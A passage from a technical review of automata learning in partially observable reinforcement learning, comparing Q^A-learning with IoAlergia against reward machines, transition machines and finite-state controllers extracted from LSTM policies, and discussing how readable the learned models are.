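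They also remark that most classic POMDP problems are so small that modern networks can easily approximate them. The LSTM agents therefore seem more likely to have failed repeatedly on Muškardin's small grids because of their inputs, exploration or tuning than because of a limit of recurrent networks, although only a new test could confirm this.

In more recent work that Tappler coauthored, Hudák and colleagues train an agent with a recurrent network on large POMDPs with discrete observations, then extract a finite-state controller, a small automaton that chooses actions and updates its own memory. One of their two extraction methods uses Alergia. The controller imitates the trained agent, whereas the automaton in Q^A-learning models the environment and helps the agent learn. Hudák and colleagues extract the controller so that a model checker can calculate exactly how well the resulting policy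 performs.

Hudák and colleagues' approach outperformed the leading POMDP solvers on problems with large state spaces. Their results show that recurrent agents can cope with large discrete problems when the training is set up carefully, and that automata learning remains useful when a network provides the memory. Like those solvers, however, Hudák and colleagues assume a complete model of the environment, which they use to simulate training episodes and evaluate the controller, so their results don't show which method would perform better when the environment is unknown.

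### Continuous observations

Q^A-learning cannot use raw continuous measurements. IoAlergia merges two nodes only if they have the same label, and two precise sensor readings are almost never identical. Nearly every node would become its own state, so the model would be as large as the recorded data. In the next episode, the first new reading would probably match no transition, so the flag in the extended state would immediately change to "undefined".

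In response, Muškardin proposes simplifying the observations first. For instance, an image segmentation program could turn a camera image into a short list of the objects in view. IoAlergia would learn an automaton over these lists, and a deep reinforcement learning algorithm would take the full image and the automaton's state as inputs. The experiments don't test this combination. Its success would depend on the simplification, because the automaton can't recover an omitted detail unless it shows up in later observations.

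Muškardin also expects the method to need less data where there is less uncertainty. In a deterministic environment, one observed difference is enough to tell two states apart, so an algorithm for deterministic automata could replace IoAlergia and its statistical tests.

*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) extends the group's work on automata learning to continuous environments with a method called CASTLE. The method starts with recorded episodes from an existing agent, at least some of them successful. It compresses each state vector to a few dimensions and groups similar vectors into clusters. IoAlergia then learns a model in which the cluster labels serve as observations. A model checker computes a policy from the model, the policy collects new episodes, and the cycle repeats until the policy solves the task consistently.

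CASTLE solved the standard control problems LunarLander, CartPole, Mountain Car and Acrobot. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, CASTLE's policy earned rewards similar to or higher than those of deep reinforcement learning agents. This is good evidence that automata learning can work with continuous measurements.

CASTLE provides only indirect evidence about partial observability, because it assumes that the agent observes the full state. In Mountain Car, for example, the agent sees both the car's position and its velocity. CASTLE loses information only when it puts different states into one cluster. IoAlergia can then split the cluster again if its members lead to different futures, much as it separates the beeps of the drinks machine. Hiding the car's velocity from the start would test whether the same mechanism can replace information that the sensors never provided.

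## Whether the learned model makes the agent easier to understand

A person can draw an automaton and follow the agent's memory through it, which is hard to do with a recurrent network. Muškardin and colleagues don't claim this advantage in their 2022 preprint, where the automaton serves only as memory. But Muškardin opens the thesis by asking how and why machine learning systems make their decisions, and offers automata learning as a way to find out. Muškardin's only such remark about Q^A-learning is that learned models could give insight into the abstract structure of a problem. Neither the preprint nor the thesis reports a user study or other test of whether the automaton helps people understand the agent.

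### What a person can read

The learned models are small. Muškardin reports 28 states each for OfficeWorld and ConfusingOfficeWorld, 26 for ThinMaze and 15 for GravityDomain. In OfficeWorld, the agent therefore normally uses only 28 rows of the Q-table, one for each model state, with four numbers in each row. A person can read them all and see which action the agent prefers in each state. If the agent makes a mistake, they can follow the recorded episode through the automaton and find the state in which it happened.

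In the first setting of the drinks machine, the learned model and the Q-table together fully explain the agent's behaviour. The model has two states labelled "beep", with tea more likely in the second. The Q-table ranks inserting a coin above pressing the button in the first state and below it in the second, so a reader can see why the agent inserts exactly two coins to get tea. An LSTM could carry out the same plan, but its hidden state has no such obvious meaning.

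The models of the grid worlds are harder to read. OfficeWorld has only 36 positions, so a model with 28 states is not much simpler than a map of the rooms. With four actions in each state, a drawing of the model would need about a hundred arrows, and more where the agent can slip.

### What stays unclear

The model's states are named only s0, s1, s2 and so on, so a reader has to guess what each one represents from the action values. In OfficeWorld, "left" is the best action in s0, s1 and s2, and its value rises from 0.75 to 1.06, so these are probably successive steps towards the next room.

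Each state also stands for a belief that IoAlergia never computes. In the drinks machine, a reader can work out the belief from the drink the button delivers, because that drink reveals the hidden state. But a state labelled "Room1" could stand for any distribution over nine positions, and a reader would need a map of the room and the histories that lead to that state to work out which one.

Relearning adds to the difficulty, because state s3 in one model may be unrelated to s3 in the next. We can therefore explain the agent in terms of these states only after the final model is learned, and the explanation won't apply to another training run.

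A readable model can also be wrong. On the second setting of the drinks machine, 10,000 episodes of uniformly random exploration leave the second and all later beeps in one state. The model would show a chance of tea of about 0.022 in that state and a coin arrow looping back to it. A reader would conclude that a third coin makes no difference, although it cuts the chance of tea by four fifths. The drawing doesn't show that the loop results from too little data. Such errors matter for more than explanation, since Muškardin also uses learned models to block unsafe actions.

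In some cases, more data of the same kind would not expose the error. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that two different automata can fit all the data from a fixed policy equally well. In their example, an agent can wait or run. Waiting shows "left" or "right" at random. Running repeats the first observation in one automaton, but shows "left" or "right" at random in the other. If the agent always waits, no amount of data can distinguish the automata, even though the agent visits every state of both. Their algorithm finds the shortest experiment that could distinguish two candidate automata, which here is to wait once and then run.

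Q^A-learning doesn't have exactly this problem while it explores, because every action has some chance of being tried. It still has a milder version, because IoAlergia tends to merge too many states where data are scarce. The model is therefore least reliable about actions the agent has rarely taken, and a person may want to ask about those actions, for example what would have happened if the agent had turned back.

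### Reward machines

Other researchers give the agent an automaton with more meaningful states. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks the events on which future rewards depend. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) learn a reward machine from traces and add its state to the agent's observation, much as Q^A-learning does with its own automaton. Unlike Q^A-learning, their method requires a labelling function that turns each step into a set of named events, and a person has to supply this function in advance.

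One of their test environments has three rooms along a hallway. A button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear in either the red or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The labelling function reports the colour of the room, whether it contains a cookie, and whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten a cookie. The ideal reward machine has four states, and each has a plain meaning:

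- there is no cookie
- there is a cookie in the red or the blue room
- the cookie is in the red room
- the cookie is in the blue room

A reader can work out these meanings because the arrows are labeled with named events. The reader learns more from an arrow labeled "pressed the button" than from one labeled "moved left and saw Room1", so the meaning comes largely from the person who chose the events.

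*Learning Reward Machines* (2021), a longer account of this work, supports that reading. It proves that if a POMDP has finitely many reachable beliefs, some reward machine can supply all the memory the agent needs. The proof builds a machine with one state for each belief and one label for each action-observation pair. Such a machine is no easier to read than a model from IoAlergia. A short list of events makes a reward machine readable, but the list can leave out something the agent needs, and Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable events may be hard.

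Their results show that the approach can work well with the right events. Their agents came close to the optimal policy in two of three grid worlds, while agents with LSTMs made little progress in any of the three, even though they also received the labels.

Muškardin and colleagues object that this approach generally can't handle changes in transition probabilities when the observations stay the same, as in GravityDomain, where a switch turns off a downward pull. The objection concerns how Toro Icarte and colleagues learn the machine. To save computation, they don't compare how often each event follows another. Instead, they search for a machine in which few different events can come next, and score each step by the logarithm of the number of possible events.

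Toro Icarte and colleagues themselves show the weakness with a gravity example. A reward machine with two states, "gravity on" and "gravity off", would be enough to solve the task. But the switch changes how often a move up succeeds without changing which events can follow. A reward machine with one state therefore gets the same score, and the search does not favor the one with two. The drinks machine would cause the same problem, because coffee and tea are both possible after every beep.

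IoAlergia compares frequencies, so it can detect the switch. If "up" works half the time with gravity on and always with gravity off, and the agent can see whether it worked, about 30 attempts in each condition are enough to detect it at ε = 0.05. This supports the objection in principle, but none of the ten agents that Muškardin tested used a reward machine, so there is no direct comparison.

### Transition machines

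A reward machine can also predict every reward and still be a poor memory for the agent. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) illustrate this in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* with an agent that sees only which of four areas it is in. It must fetch a key from the orange room, enter the locked cyan room, visit the toilet there, and then sit on a sofa in the green room. Sitting down too early ends the episode without a reward.

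The smallest reward machine for this task has two states, one before the visit to the toilet and one after. It predicts all the rewards but doesn't record whether the agent has the key. In the corridor, an agent with this memory can't tell whether to try the locked door or look for the key. Wu and colleagues therefore add a transition machine, an automaton that predicts the next observation instead of the reward. It records whether the agent has the key, because the key determines whether moving up from the corridor leads into the cyan room.

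Q^A-learning has only the equivalent of a transition machine, since IoAlergia never receives the rewards. In this example, IoAlergia could learn from the locked door that the key matters, but its model would not record the visit to the toilet, which affects only a later reward.

Keeping the two kinds of memory apart can also make them much smaller. Wu and colleagues first learn the transition machine, then add its state to the observations from which they learn the reward machine. On a 25 × 25 grid with 1,000 traces, the transition machine had seven states and the reward machine had two. When the transition machine's state was left out of the observations, the reward machine had 218 states. With 10,000 traces, the reward machine had two states with this addition and 15 without it. A Q-learning agent that used the two small machines as memory reached the optimal policy.

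Their algorithm merges the states of a prefix tree, as IoAlergia does. It applies only to deterministic POMDPs, in which each action has a single possible outcome in each hidden state, so it needs no statistical tests, which makes it fast. On a 3 × 3 grid it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for a method based on integer linear programming and 104 seconds for one based on hidden Markov models. On a 4 × 4 grid it took 3.9 seconds, while the other two took about 5,500 and more than 6,000 seconds. On a 5 × 5 grid it took 56 seconds, and the other two timed out.

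The restriction rules out GravityDomain and the drinks machine, and the method still needs a labelling function. Wu and colleagues describe their smaller reward machines as more interpretable, but they measured size and speed, not how well people understood them.

### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Another way to get readable memory is to train a recurrent network first and then look for an automaton inside it. This relies on an old hypothesis that similar hidden states form clusters and each cluster corresponds to one automaton state. In chapter 6 of the thesis, Muškardin tests the hypothesis on networks for which the correct automaton is known.

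The networks learned to decide whether a word belongs to a formal language. Most experiments used regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognise. Muškardin fed each test word to the network and the smallest correct automaton at the same time, and recorded which automaton state went with each hidden state of the network. A clustering algorithm then grouped the hidden states without access to this record. A clustering counted as perfect if all the hidden states in each cluster went with the same automaton state.

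Of the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy on regular languages, k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of clusters, gave perfect results for only 49 when it used one cluster per automaton state. With eight clusters per state, it succeeded for 783, or 58%. The networks usually contained enough information to tell the states apart, since a simple classifier with access to the record, which k-means lacked, separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks. Without the record, it took about 67 clusters on average to represent automata with eight or nine states. In practice nobody would know the number of states in advance, so the choice of eight clusters per state would itself be a guess.

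The mean shift algorithm scored far better, with perfect clusterings for 1,331 networks, but it produced an average of 391 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states. If nearly every hidden state has its own cluster, a perfect clustering is trivial and explains little.

Context-free languages, such as correctly nested brackets, require a memory that can grow without limit. K-means with eight clusters per state was perfect for at most 16 of the 600 networks trained on these languages, depending on how much of that memory the clusters had to match. More accurate networks had clearer clusters on regular languages but not on context-free ones. Muškardin concludes that clustering alone is not a sound basis for analysing recurrent networks. The results show that a network can solve a task with finite memory without organising its hidden states in a way that is easy to recover, but none of these networks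 was a reinforcement learning policy, so the figures don't measure how often the approach would fail on an agent.

Hudák and colleagues record what a trained LSTM policy observes and does, then fit a finite-state controller to this behaviour without clustering. They fit it with either Alergia or a second network they call self-interpretable, whose memory can take only a fixed number of values. The table shows results for five of their seven single-environment problems (higher is better), with the average number of memory nodes in brackets. SAYNT is a leading solver that works directly from the model of the environment.

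| Problem | Hidden states | Observations | SAYNT | LSTM policy | Controller from Alergia | Controller from second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
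| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

The controllers perform almost as well as the networks and clearly beat SAYNT on the larger problems. Hudák and colleagues set a limit of three nodes for the second network, so the table shows that three were nearly enough, but not that the method arrived at that number by itself.

Even a controller with three nodes can be hard to read, because it needs a rule for every combination of node and observation. That makes 66 rules for maze-10, which a person could check, but about 474,000 for evade-n17. The model checker that evaluates the controllers can handle that many, but Hudák and colleagues don't test whether people can understand the controllers.

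Limiting memory reduced performance more when one controller had to handle many versions of an environment. On a problem with 7,056 versions, the extracted controller fell further behind the LSTM policy as that policy improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the limit on the second network's memory, it matched the LSTM policy again, so the limit had caused the loss. A controller that performs worse than the LSTM policy leaves out something the policy does, so it only partly explains the policy.

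Q^A-learning doesn't have this gap, because its automaton is the memory the agent uses. Even if the automaton is wrong about the environment, it correctly shows which histories the agent treats as the same. This is the best reason to expect Q^A-learning to be easier to understand than a recurrent network, but it applies fully only to the tabular version. If a deep network took the automaton's state and a camera image as inputs, as Muškardin proposes for larger problems, a person could still read the automaton, but the choice of actions would be made inside the network.
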